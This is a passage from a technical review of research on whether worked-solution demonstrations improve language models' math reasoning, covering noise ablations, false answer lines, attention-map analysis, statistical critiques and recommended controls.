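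Cheng and colleagues reasonably attribute the small leads for demonstrations to chance, but a half-point lead for zero-shot prompting on GSM8K would be equally weak evidence. The results on MATH are better evidence that demonstrations don't help these models, because the test is larger and nearly all the differences go in the same direction. Those differences aren't independent, though, since every prompt was tested on the same 5,000 questions.

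### Weaker and older models

Earlier research had found benefits from well-chosen demonstrations, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven small or older models. Eight demonstrations substantially raised the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, but LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any.

Model size alone does not explain this division. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as the older Qwen-7B, yet only Qwen-7B needed the demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer need examples because their training data included so many step-by-step solutions.

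They also argue that the weaker models' gains must come from better reasoning, because the corrected scorer removed the effect of format. But the scorer can read the number in the box only if the reply contains a box. An older model may be worse at following the instruction to box its answer, and the demonstrations in the paper's appendix end with a boxed answer that the model can imitate. Unless the scorer also accepted unboxed answers, part of the gain could still come from format. Comparing the share of replies with no readable answer, with and without demonstrations, would show how large that part is.

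### Solutions written by stronger models

Ordinary demonstrations might also be too simple to teach a strong model anything. Cheng and colleagues tested this by using solutions from two more capable models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, as demonstrations for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 was trained to write long reasoning before answering.

In one of these demonstrations, Kalinda and her mom are doing a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mom places half as many. Together they place 6 a minute, so they need 360 / 6 = 60 minutes, or 1 hour. DeepSeek-R1's solution takes several paragraphs of informal commentary, with pauses to reread the question and check its meaning. Because its solutions are long, the researchers used at most four in a prompt.

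Both kinds of solution generally worked better than the ordinary eight demonstrations. Some prompts also beat zero-shot prompting, including one with six Qwen2.5-Max solutions for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH. This is a weak exception to the paper's summary, which states that the improved demonstrations did not raise reasoning performance. The experiment covered three models, two benchmarks, two sources of solutions and several prompt lengths, so a few combinations would beat zero-shot prompting by chance. Repeating the test with other sets of six solutions would show whether the gain is real.

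According to Cheng and colleagues, the models did not copy DeepSeek-R1's self-checking. The better solutions still affected their accuracy, so the models used something from the demonstrations.

### Noise in the demonstrated solutions

The researchers then gave the same three Qwen2.5 models damaged demonstrations. They started with eight ordinary demonstrations, eight written by Qwen2.5-Max, or four written by DeepSeek-R1, and altered them in three ways. The table shows each change in a shortened solution to the puzzle problem.

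| Condition | Demonstrated solution |
|---|---|
| Base | Together they place 4 + 2 = 6 pieces a minute, so they need 360 / 6 = 60 minutes. |
| Noise50 (a random half of the tokens replaced) | Together XXX place 4 XXX 2 = XXX pieces XXX minute, XXX they XXX 360 / XXX = 60 XXX |
| Shuffle (all words in random order) | minutes 6 they = a 360 Together pieces 4 so 60 / need place + 2 minute 6 they = |
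| Replace-xxx (all words replaced) | XXX XXX XXX XXX XXX XXX |

The last two conditions, both based on DeepSeek-R1's solution, damage only that solution in the printed examples. The question about the puzzle and the instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box remain readable. Replace-xxx is therefore milder than Replace_All in the earlier GSM8K experiment, which also blanked the question. It adds one of the combinations that experiment lacked, a readable question with neither a rationale nor an answer line.

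In most settings, the noise did not lower accuracy significantly. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better when half the tokens were "XXX" than when the solutions were intact. These models evidently could reach their usual scores without readable solutions, and they did not copy the placeholder into their own replies.

Cheng and colleagues ran the noise tests only on Qwen2.5 models, which ordinary demonstrations had not helped. The result therefore shows only that this kind of damage is mostly harmless to strong models. Testing which part of a demonstration is useful requires models that gain from demonstrations, such as LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. If blank solutions raised their accuracy as much as intact ones, the gain could not depend on the reasoning shown.

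The noise, like the earlier blanking, contains no mistakes. A shuffled solution to the puzzle problem still includes 4, 6, 360 and 60, and it doesn't present a wrong method.

Blank solutions also serve as a control for length. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes an experiment in which padding prompts to increasing lengths improved performance at first, but accuracy eventually fell below that of a CoT prompt with no demonstrations. If prompts with intact solutions and prompts with blank ones score below zero-shot by the same amount, the extra length is a more likely cause than the solutions' content.

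### Whether the models ignore the demonstrations

Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations and rely on the instructions. They supported this with maps of the model's attention. As the model processes a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The main attention map shows one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for one randomly chosen GSM8K question. Other maps average all the heads in each layer and cover a MATH problem. In all of them, the reply tokens put low attention weight on the demonstrations and higher weight on the template and the test question.

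The colors in these maps do not show the weights directly. To make small values visible, the researchers converted each weight *w* to

1 + max(ln(*w* + 10⁻⁷), −15) / 15.

The map converts an attention weight of 1 to a value of 1, and any weight below about two ten-millionths to 0. It colors each token separately, but the demonstrations contain many more tokens than the question. Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.0003 each, and the rest of the prompt contains 100 tokens with a weight of 0.007 each. The map would give each demonstration token a value of 0.46 and each of the other tokens 0.67. The demonstrations would look much less important, yet they would receive 30% of the attention. If their tokens had a value of 0.2 instead, they would receive less than 1%. A measure of how much the model uses the demonstrations should at least add up the weights of their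 tokens.

The demonstrations could influence the reply even if the total were very low. As the model reads the prompt, information from the demonstrations can pass into the tokens of the test question, and from there into the reply. An average over every head in a layer could also easily hide a few heads that matter far more than the average suggests. In the classification experiments by Halawi and colleagues, removing about 1% of the heads closed more than a third of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations.

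A more direct test is to remove text and check whether the reply changes. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used a program that deletes pieces of a demonstration and keeps each deletion only if the model's output stays equivalent. The models had to translate programming requests into logical formulas in a fixed notation. Across six models, the program could delete 65% of the demonstration's characters on average. It mostly removed ordinary prose and kept the identifiers and formulas, so the models needed the parts that showed the notation. Cheng and colleagues' models could already write a solution to a word problem, so they might need much less of a demonstration.

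*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that models given fully worked demonstrations of related tasks scored lower on science questions than models given none, so the demonstrations did affect the models' answers.

### Equal scores and different errors

Cheng and colleagues' own error counts are also hard to reconcile with the claim that models ignore demonstrations. LLaMA3.1-8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but it failed on partly different problems. It got 91 problems wrong with both prompts, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them. It got the remaining 1,045 of the test's 1,319 problems right both times.

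| | Right with zero-shot | Wrong with zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Right with eight demonstrations | 1,045 | 92 |
| Wrong with eight demonstrations | 91 | 91 |

The two accuracies are 86.1% and 86.2%, a difference of one problem, although the outcome changed on 183 problems, or 14% of the test. (The text presents these counts as a comparison of two prompts, but the accompanying diagrams compare three, so the counts may leave out some errors.)

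The 183 changed outcomes also give a better estimate of the comparison's sampling error. Problems answered correctly with both prompts, or incorrectly with both, don't affect the difference between the scores, so the standard error of that difference is about √183 / 1,319, or 1.0 point. The result is compatible with demonstrations helping or hurting this model by up to about 2 points. At this rate of changed outcomes, an experiment would need about 270,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points at the 5% significance level.

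Cheng and colleagues attribute the changed outcomes to demonstrations subtly influencing the model's internal activations and its path through a problem. But the counts do not show whether the content of the demonstrations caused the changes, because almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a small change to the prompt can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, since it repeats a reply only if the prompt is exactly the same.

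Instability alone could produce the observed counts, even if the eight demonstrations had no more effect than a different greeting at the start of the prompt. Suppose LLaMA3.1-8B always fails 52 problems and fails each of another 436 at random on 30% of prompts, whatever those prompts contain. Any two prompts would then share about 52 + 436 × 0.3² ≈ 91 errors, and each would have about 436 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 92 errors that the other does not.

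The comparison therefore needs a control that changes the prompt in a way that should not matter. An experimenter could add a blank line to the zero-shot prompt or replace the label "Question:" with "Problem:", and count how many outcomes change. If about 180 did, the demonstrations would have had no more effect than a trivial edit. If only 20 did, most of the 183 changes would come from the demonstrations. Several such edits would be better than one, because a single edit might be unusually disruptive. Comparing different sets of eight demonstrations would also show how much the outcomes depend on which solutions the model sees.

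### Replications on GSM8K

The closest replication is by Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Working at about the same time as Cheng and colleagues, they tested three models on GSM8K, including Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. They averaged ten runs, each with a different random set of demonstrations, so one unusually good or bad set was less likely to determine the result.

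They also confirmed that the scoring method can make demonstrations appear to help. One of their two methods looked for a number after four hash signs, the format of the GSM8K training solutions. The other asked the model in a further prompt to return only its final answer. With a single demonstration, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second, for the same solutions. With 16 demonstrations, it scored 81.1% and 84.5%. The gain by the first method came mainly from the model learning to write the hash signs.

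The table gives accuracy in per cent. For both rows with demonstrations, the further prompt extracted the answer.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight demonstrations from GSM8K | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight demonstrations written by the model itself | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

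These results are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' view that ordinary demonstrations don't help such models, but not with the idea that the models ignore demonstrations. Mathstral scored 13 points lower with the GSM8K solutions than with zero-shot CoT. Fewer than 1% of its replies lacked a usable answer, so the scorer doesn't explain the drop. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts the model from the problem.

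Solutions in the model's own style avoided nearly all of this loss. To produce them, the researchers told each model to think step by step while solving the training problems, then kept the solutions with correct final answers. Both sets of demonstrations therefore had correct answers, but they differed in more than style, because the model's own set excluded every problem the model had failed to solve.

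The researchers tried to remove model-written solutions that reached the right answer without properly justifying it, along with irrelevant text after a solution. This changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B. These two models apparently did not need every demonstration to be complete, but the cleaning program used only a simple check and may have missed many weak solutions.

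Demonstrations still helped Llama-3.1-8B slightly in one case. With 16 of its own step-by-step solutions in the prompt, it scored 84.4%, 3 points above zero-shot CoT. This study used at most 16 demonstrations per prompt, while *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) examines prompts with many more.

Other studies found the same general pattern while investigating different questions. *TEMPER* (2026) tests whether emotional wording affects mathematical reasoning. Its twelve open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight demonstrations and 80.9% with zero-shot CoT. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual test derived from GSM8K-style problems, most of the models often did worse with demonstrations. The exception was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. Eight demonstrations raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points on the original problems, but by more than 5 points when the problems contained irrelevant information.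 Demonstrations may therefore help a model with confusing problems even if they help it little with standard ones.

### Base models and the models of 2026

Demonstrations affect base models less uniformly than the instruction-tuned models that Cheng and colleagues used. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) measured the share of GSM8K problems that a base model solved at least once in 20 attempts. Demonstrations raised this share from 56.7% to 73.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 97.7% to 93.0% for Qwen3-8B. All three Qwen3 models in the paper did worse on GSM8K with demonstrations, although the paper states that base models improve with them.

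Demonstrations still matter for measuring some recent base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a new base model, reports that MATH-500 scores changed substantially with the quality and length of the demonstrated solutions, and that longer solutions generally helped. Harder problems were tested with zero-shot prompts because demonstrations could restrict how long a model reasoned. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base could solve difficult problems without demonstrations, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse.

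Demonstrations might help a base model partly by changing how it begins its reply. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base model Olmo-3-7B no demonstrations, but made every reply start with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained further by reinforcement learning. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in the model's training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting a reply with "Chicken" also led it to reason.

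A fixed opening contains no method or answer, yet it makes the model solve more problems, unlike an answer line that only helps a scorer find the result. Tests of demonstrations in base models therefore also need a zero-shot control with a fixed opening. Without it, a researcher could credit the demonstrated reasoning with a gain that a single word can produce.

Nobody seems to have repeated the noise tests on the leading models of 2026. These models can use demonstrations when a task requires it. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Haiku 5.5 had to combine a written description of a statistical task with demonstrations of it. In most conditions, when they could reason first, both models extracted nearly as much information from the prompt as an ideal statistical learner would. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol learned slowly from the demonstrations.

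That task differs from GSM8K because the models could not already know the rule. GSM8K is too easy for the leading models, so the noise tests would need harder problems. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) has a suitable design, in which experimenters take up to 12 demonstrations and delete, reorder or repeat steps or slightly change the numbers. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also altered demonstrations for math word problems but kept them correct, so it does not test blank or false ones.

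## Wrong final answers and mismatched reasoning

Some tests, unlike the experiments with "xxx", keep the demonstrations readable but falsify the answers or attach reasoning to the wrong questions. A few false answers barely lowered a model's accuracy, but dozens could halve it, at least when they contradicted the reasoning before them.

### False answers after correct reasoning

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test alongside their experiment with swapped operators. They kept the GSM8K rationales correct and replaced only the final answers with random numbers. The grove demonstration would still calculate 21 - 15 = 6, but it might end with "So the answer is 43." With four or five of these demonstrations, accuracy was about the same as with correct ones, but with 40 it fell by nearly half.

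The first result suggests that models released in 2024 hardly needed correct final answers in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The second is harder to interpret, because a wrong reply can go wrong in two places. Yang and colleagues write the probability of a reply as

P(*r*, *a* | *X*, *q*) = P(*r* | *X*, *q*) × P(*a* | *X*, *q*, *r*),

where *X* is the set of demonstrations, *q* the test question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the final answer. Forty false answers all show that the number in the answer line need not follow from the reasoning. A model that picked up only this habit would reason as well as before and then write an unrelated number. If its reasoning was right on 80% of the problems and its answer line agreed with the reasoning half the time, its measured accuracy would be 40%.

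The published results don't show whether the models' reasoning stayed correct. Scoring the last calculation in each reply as well as the answer line would show whether it did. If the last calculations were still right, the false answers in the demonstrations affected only the final step.

Swapping "yes" and "no" in the coin-flip demonstrations reduced accuracy more sharply than wrong answers did on GSM8K, and an 8-billion-parameter model systematically gave the opposite answer. Like flipped labels in classification, swapped answers give the model a rule to follow, while random numbers do not.

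There appears to be no test that changes only the final answers in MATH demonstrations, or in GSM8K demonstrations for models newer than these.

A theoretical study is consistent with the result with four or five demonstrations. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on invented regression problems. Each demonstration had an input, an intermediate result calculated from it, and a final result equal to the intermediate one plus a little random noise. Adding more noise to the final results hardly changed the network's predictions, but adding the same amount to the inputs or intermediate results made the predictions much worse.

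The setup resembles a word problem in one respect, since an answer line usually repeats the last result of the rationale. But the noise was random, so the network could not learn a consistent wrong rule from it, and the network had learned nothing else in training that it could use instead.

Cui and colleagues then tested real models with demonstrations that each gave a wrong solution, labelled it as wrong, explained the error and ended with a correct solution. On GSM8K, four models scored between 0.5 points lower and 2.4 points higher than with ordinary demonstrations. The largest gain, for GPT-3.5, is about one and a half standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that clearly labelled mistakes did no harm.

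### Solutions that models wrote themselves

Unlike a random number used as the final answer, an ordinary mistake is usually consistent with the reasoning before it. For example, when a model misreads a problem, its final answer still tends to follow from its steps. Researchers can collect many such mistakes by having models write the demonstrations.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) had a model solve the training problems, kept only the solutions with correct final answers, and used many of them as demonstrations in each prompt. They called this reinforced in-context learning. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), it outperformed ordinary demonstrations across a broad range of prompt lengths.

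*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) recounts that giving a model many problems without solutions could substantially improve its performance. Unsolved problems show neither a correct answer nor the layout of a solution, so they must help in some other way. They may cue skills the model already has. If so, the model strictly needs the answers only when the task is new to it.

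Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, applied the same filter to solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found that a few demonstrations often accounted for much of the benefit of a long prompt. On a task about geometric shapes, the ten or so most useful demonstrations worked at least as well as the 30 least useful. All the demonstrations had correct answers, so something else must have made some much more useful than others.

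Two earlier checks by hand looked at demonstrations that no one had filtered. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), a model wrote related problems and solutions before it solved the problem it had been given. The researchers read 50 successes and 50 failures on GSM8K and MATH:

| Demonstrations the model wrote | Before a success | Before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, with correct solutions | 35 | 28 |
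| Relevant, with incorrect solutions | 9 | 12 |
| Irrelevant | 6 | 10 |

Incorrect solutions were almost as common before successes as before failures. The small difference may arise simply because a model that is weak on a topic is likely to fail on both the related problems and the actual problem.

*Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) reports a more negative result from a similar check. Only two of 40 successes had both sound reasoning and more than two fundamentally flawed demonstrations, though sets with that many flawed demonstrations may have been rare.

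### Correct and wrong solutions compared

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues had each model attempt every training problem ten times, with some randomness. They built one set of demonstrations from the solutions with correct final answers and another from those with wrong ones. Both sets worked better than the solutions supplied with the dataset.

They repeated part of the comparison with new demonstrations in five random orders. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the geometry problems in MATH.

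| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B, dataset's solutions | Llama-3.1-8B, its own wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-14B, dataset's solutions | Qwen2.5-14B, its own wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| 32 | 22.2 | 35.9 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| 64 | 26.0 | 35.6 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| 90 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

Llama's scores with the dataset's solutions also depended heavily on the order of those solutions, with standard deviations between 3.6 and 8.1 points. With Llama's own wrong solutions, the standard deviation was never above 1.6 points.

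These figures don't show that wrong solutions helped Llama solve geometry problems, because the dataset's solutions may have hurt it, as GSM8K's solutions hurt Mathstral in the experiments by Pushkin and colleagues. A zero-shot score would show whether the wrong solutions raised Llama's score or just didn't lower it. Part of the gap could also come from format, if Llama was more likely to box its answer after seeing solutions in its own style.

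Another comparison avoids the dataset's style by giving Llama solutions written by the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, apparently ones with correct answers. Llama scored between 33.5% and 35.6% with them, no better than with its own wrong solutions, which were in its usual style.

The comparison between a model's own correct and wrong solutions is flawed in a different way, because the two sets probably contain different questions. A question can enter the correct set only if the model solves it at least once in ten attempts, and the wrong set only if the model fails at least once. If the model solves a question with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the question can enter the correct set with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ and the wrong set with probability 1 − *p*¹⁰.

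| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance of at least one correct solution | Chance of at least one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% |

The wrong set therefore leaves out most of the easiest problems and includes some that the model can almost never solve. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which might make better demonstrations even if they contain an error. Wrong answers could therefore do some harm that the harder problems offset. Chung and colleagues don't describe matching the two sets by difficulty. They could remove the difference by using only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and taking one correct and one wrong solution to each.

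The Qwen3 models made too few mistakes for the researchers to build a large set of wrong solutions, so they used each model's first solution, whether or not it was correct. On number theory problems, using these solutions as demonstrations beat using the dataset's by 3.0 to 4.5 points for Qwen3-14B and by 0.2 to 3.0 points for Qwen3-8B. This supports the view that models do well with demonstrations in their own style, but not the paper's further claim that the advantage shrinks as models get stronger, since the larger model gained more at every prompt length.

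The 90 wrong solutions were harmless, while 40 random answers halved accuracy. The models and problems differed, but so did the pattern the demonstrations gave the model to imitate. A model that imitates its own wrong solutions will still write a series of steps and report the answer they lead to. The individual mistakes vary, so there is no single error to copy. With random answers, the answer line repeatedly fails to follow from the reasoning, and a model that imitates this will get nearly every problem wrong. If this explanation is right, attaching random answers to a model's own solutions should also do serious damage, which would be easy to test.

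### One rationale for every question

Chung and colleagues also tested the reasoning separately from the answers. They kept every question and final answer in a set of geometry demonstrations but replaced each rationale with the one from the first demonstration. If a model uses only the format or the pairing of questions with answers, this change should make little difference.

The scores below fit a test set of 479 questions, so the table also gives the number of questions that each model answered correctly.

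| Model | Rationales | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matched | 57.62% (276) | 67.01% (321) | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same one repeated | 57.62% (276) | 65.76% (315) | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matched | 66.17% (317) | 73.07% (350) | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same one repeated | 67.01% (321) | 70.56% (338) | 17 |

The repeated rationale did not reduce the number of correct answers with 16 demonstrations, but with 128, Qwen3-8B answered six fewer questions correctly and Qwen3-14B twelve fewer. Chung and colleagues call this direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations.

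Gaps of six and twelve questions are too small to support that conclusion. If the outcome differed between the two prompts on 14% of the questions, as it did between two prompts for LLaMA3.1-8B in Cheng and colleagues' error counts, about 67 outcomes would differ, and the standard error of the gap would be √67, or about eight questions. The observed gaps are 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors. They would be much stronger evidence if the repeated rationale had changed only six and twelve outcomes, all for the worse, but the totals don't show whether that happened.

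The order of the demonstrations mattered about as much as their rationales. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues arranged the same 128 geometry demonstrations in two orders, one with gradual transitions between topics and one with abrupt transitions. Qwen3-14B scored 74.32% with the first and 71.80% with the second. This 2.5-point difference is the same size as the loss from the repeated rationale.

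However, the table also shows that going from 16 to 128 demonstrations helped both models even when the rationales did not match the questions. Qwen3-8B kept 87% of the gain it made with matched rationales, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than matched rationales, perhaps the additional questions and answers or the longer prompt.

Repeating the first rationale also removes variety, since the ordinary prompt contains 128 solutions and the altered one contains a single solution 128 times. A fall in performance might therefore come from the loss of variety rather than the mismatch between questions and reasoning. The prompt's length may change too, unless the first rationale is of average length. Moving the 128 rationales to different questions would preserve variety and length. When Zhou and colleagues made that change in base-9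 addition, GPT-3.5's score fell by about 12 points.

Mismatched reasoning hurt older models much more. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 3.0% when Madaan and colleagues paired each demonstration question with a rationale from another example. PaLM had no separate stage of reasoning, so if it imitated a rationale about the wrong problem, it had nothing else to base its answer on. The Qwen3 models work through the problem in a "thinking" segment before writing the visible solution, and they have had far more training on mathematics.

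Demonstrations do less harm when they don't match the test question than when their rationales don't match their own questions. Yang and colleagues gave base models GSM8K problems after demonstrations of different tasks, such as judging sentences about sports, in which each rationale fitted its question. The models still wrote mathematical solutions, and some of these prompts worked nearly as well as GSM8K demonstrations and clearly better than zero-shot CoT.

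The researchers concluded that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its content. For base models, though, some of the advantage over zero-shot CoT may come from learning when to stop and how to state an answer. Sports demonstrations can teach both as well as mathematical ones can. With any of the demonstrations, the models also copied finer features of the writing, using more connecting words, such as "so" and "then", and fewer verbs than they did zero-shot.

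### Why more demonstrations helped reasoning models

Chung and colleagues found that additional worked solutions helped mainly reasoning models, which write a long thinking segment before they reply. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily on mathematics as the prompt grew. Models without a thinking segment improved on classification but were erratic on mathematics, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes got worse.

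Chung and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can use its thinking segment to work out the procedure the demonstrations share and then apply it, while a model that starts its visible solution immediately is more likely to imitate the surface of the text. They tested this by turning off the thinking segment in prompts with 128 demonstrations.

| Model | Thinking | Geometry | Number theory | Questions about detective novels |
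|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | On | 73.07% | 91.30% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 65.76% | 88.15% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 67.01% | 84.63% | 69.48% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 62.63% | 79.81% | 66.88% |

Thinking raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but it would probably do so with any prompt. The hypothesis is that thinking makes *additional demonstrations* more useful. Testing it requires four scores for each model and task, with thinking on and off at both 16 and 128 demonstrations. On geometry, Qwen3-14B gained 7 points from 16 to 128 demonstrations with thinking on. If it also gained 7 with thinking off, thinking would raise the score without helping the model learn from the prompt.

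The length of the thinking segments is better evidence. Qwen3-14B's thinking was 24% shorter and its accuracy was higher with 128 geometry demonstrations than with 16. The model apparently needed less work to find a method, although it may also have imitated the short solutions in the prompt.

The style of the demonstrations could explain the split between the two types of model, even if both learn procedures equally well. The solutions in MATH are often terse. A model that reasons only in its visible reply may skip steps when it imitates them, and more demonstrations make the imitation stronger. A reasoning model can do its full working before it writes an equally terse reply. Llama's results fit this account, since it did better and was far more stable with solutions in its own style, even when those solutions were wrong.

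Reasoning models don't always benefit from demonstrations, however. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.2 scored 75.99% on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 75.78% with 128. Qwen3-14B did not improve on geometry between 16 and 64 demonstrations (66.18% and 65.14%), so its entire gain came from the last doubling, to 128. In Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), *From Harm to Help*, five reasoning models did worse on difficult competition mathematics and science questions when given one to three detailed solutions to related problems.

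### A false answer to the test question

Garcia had models read worked solutions to the test question itself. In one experiment with GSM8K problems, all the reasoning was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer, and the model had to give only the final answer.

The table covers the models that Garcia tested on 100 problems each, with the same form of solution. The two columns don't have to add up to 100% because a model could also give some other wrong answer.

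| Model | Gave the false answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 90% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The smaller models mostly repeated the false answer even though the preceding reasoning led to the right one. The effect nearly vanished at 32 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, since Phi-4 followed the false answer five times as often as a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Training on reasoning did not prevent the effect in the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The base model showed the effect too, so instruction tuning did not cause it, and in Qwen2.5-7B tuning seems to have weakened it.

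When Qwen2.5-3B was given its own correct solutions with false answer lines attached, it followed the false answer in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for solutions from the dataset. Unfamiliar writing therefore doesn't explain this behavior either.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
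|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. Averaged over the table, correcting the answer line raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76.5 points, while correcting the reasoning raised it by 21.5. The reasoning made almost no difference when the answer line was correct, since a model could copy that line, but when the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 31 for Qwen3-8B. So these models did use the reasoning, but often not enough to reject a false conclusion.

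The position of the false answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it to a heading before the question, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it in only 2% of cases and was 94% accurate. The false answers in few-shot demonstrations are also separated from the model's reply, and they belong to other problems. This may be why four or five of them did so little harm in the GSM8K test by Yang and colleagues, even though models of a similar size readily copied a false answer to the question they were asked.

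### The question-only control

A model that gives the right answer after reading a corrupted solution may have ignored the solution and answered from the question alone. To check for this, Garcia also gave the models each question without a solution. Qwen2.5-3B answered 97% correctly with an intact solution and 6% with the question alone, so it depended on the solution for this task. Its responses to changes in the solution are therefore some evidence of how it used the text.

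If the model had scored 95% with the question alone, corrupting the solution might have left its accuracy near 97%. That would not show that the corrupted steps were unimportant, because the model might not have used any of the steps. Garcia ran into this problem in an early trial with easy arithmetic comparisons, many of which models could answer unaided, and replaced them with harder ones.

The control was especially useful for Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 30% of the problems from the question alone. It could have avoided following the false answer lines by solving the problems independently. But on the 70 problems it could not answer this way, it followed the false line only once and answered 93% correctly, so it must have taken those answers from the reasoning in the text.

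The size of the gap also depends on whether the model can reason before it answers. The 6% for Qwen2.5-3B comes from asking for an answer immediately. When the same model wrote out its own reasoning first, it solved 49% of the problems in one of Garcia's experiments and 56% in another. If a test lets the model reason first, the control should too. Otherwise, the experimenter will overestimate how much the model needs the supplied text.

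Tests of few-shot demonstrations need zero-shot CoT as a control, to check whether the demonstrations help at all. In the noise tests by Cheng and colleagues, the strong Qwen2.5 models score no higher with demonstrations than with zero-shot CoT, so their stable scores are weak evidence about how a model uses demonstrations.

The control limits only what we can conclude from a stable score. A large fall in accuracy is still informative, even if the model could have solved the problems without demonstrations. If 40 false answers halve such a model's accuracy, it must be using something in the demonstrations.

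## Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Demonstrations can make a model less accurate than it would be with none, even if every answer and rationale in them is correct. The harm can come from the kind of input they show, or from the model copying a single number from them into its reply.

### Correctness and utility

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues separated two properties of a demonstration. It is *correct* if its answer fits its input. If *g* is the rule that gives the right answer to any input, this means

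*yᵢ* = *g*(*xᵢ*).

Its *utility* is the change in the model's error rate when the experimenter removes it from the prompt:

utility of demonstration *i* = error without *i* − error with *i*.

Suppose a model gets 6% of the test questions wrong with a particular demonstration in its prompt and 4% wrong without it. That demonstration has a utility of −2 percentage points, even if it is correct. Utility, unlike correctness, depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the test questions as well as the demonstration itself.

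Qiu and colleagues measured utility indirectly. They altered the inputs of some demonstrations, gave each new input its correct answer, and compared the scores. A lower score shows that the altered demonstrations are less useful than the originals, but it shows that the whole set does harm only if it is below the zero-shot score.

### Film reviews with the opposite meaning

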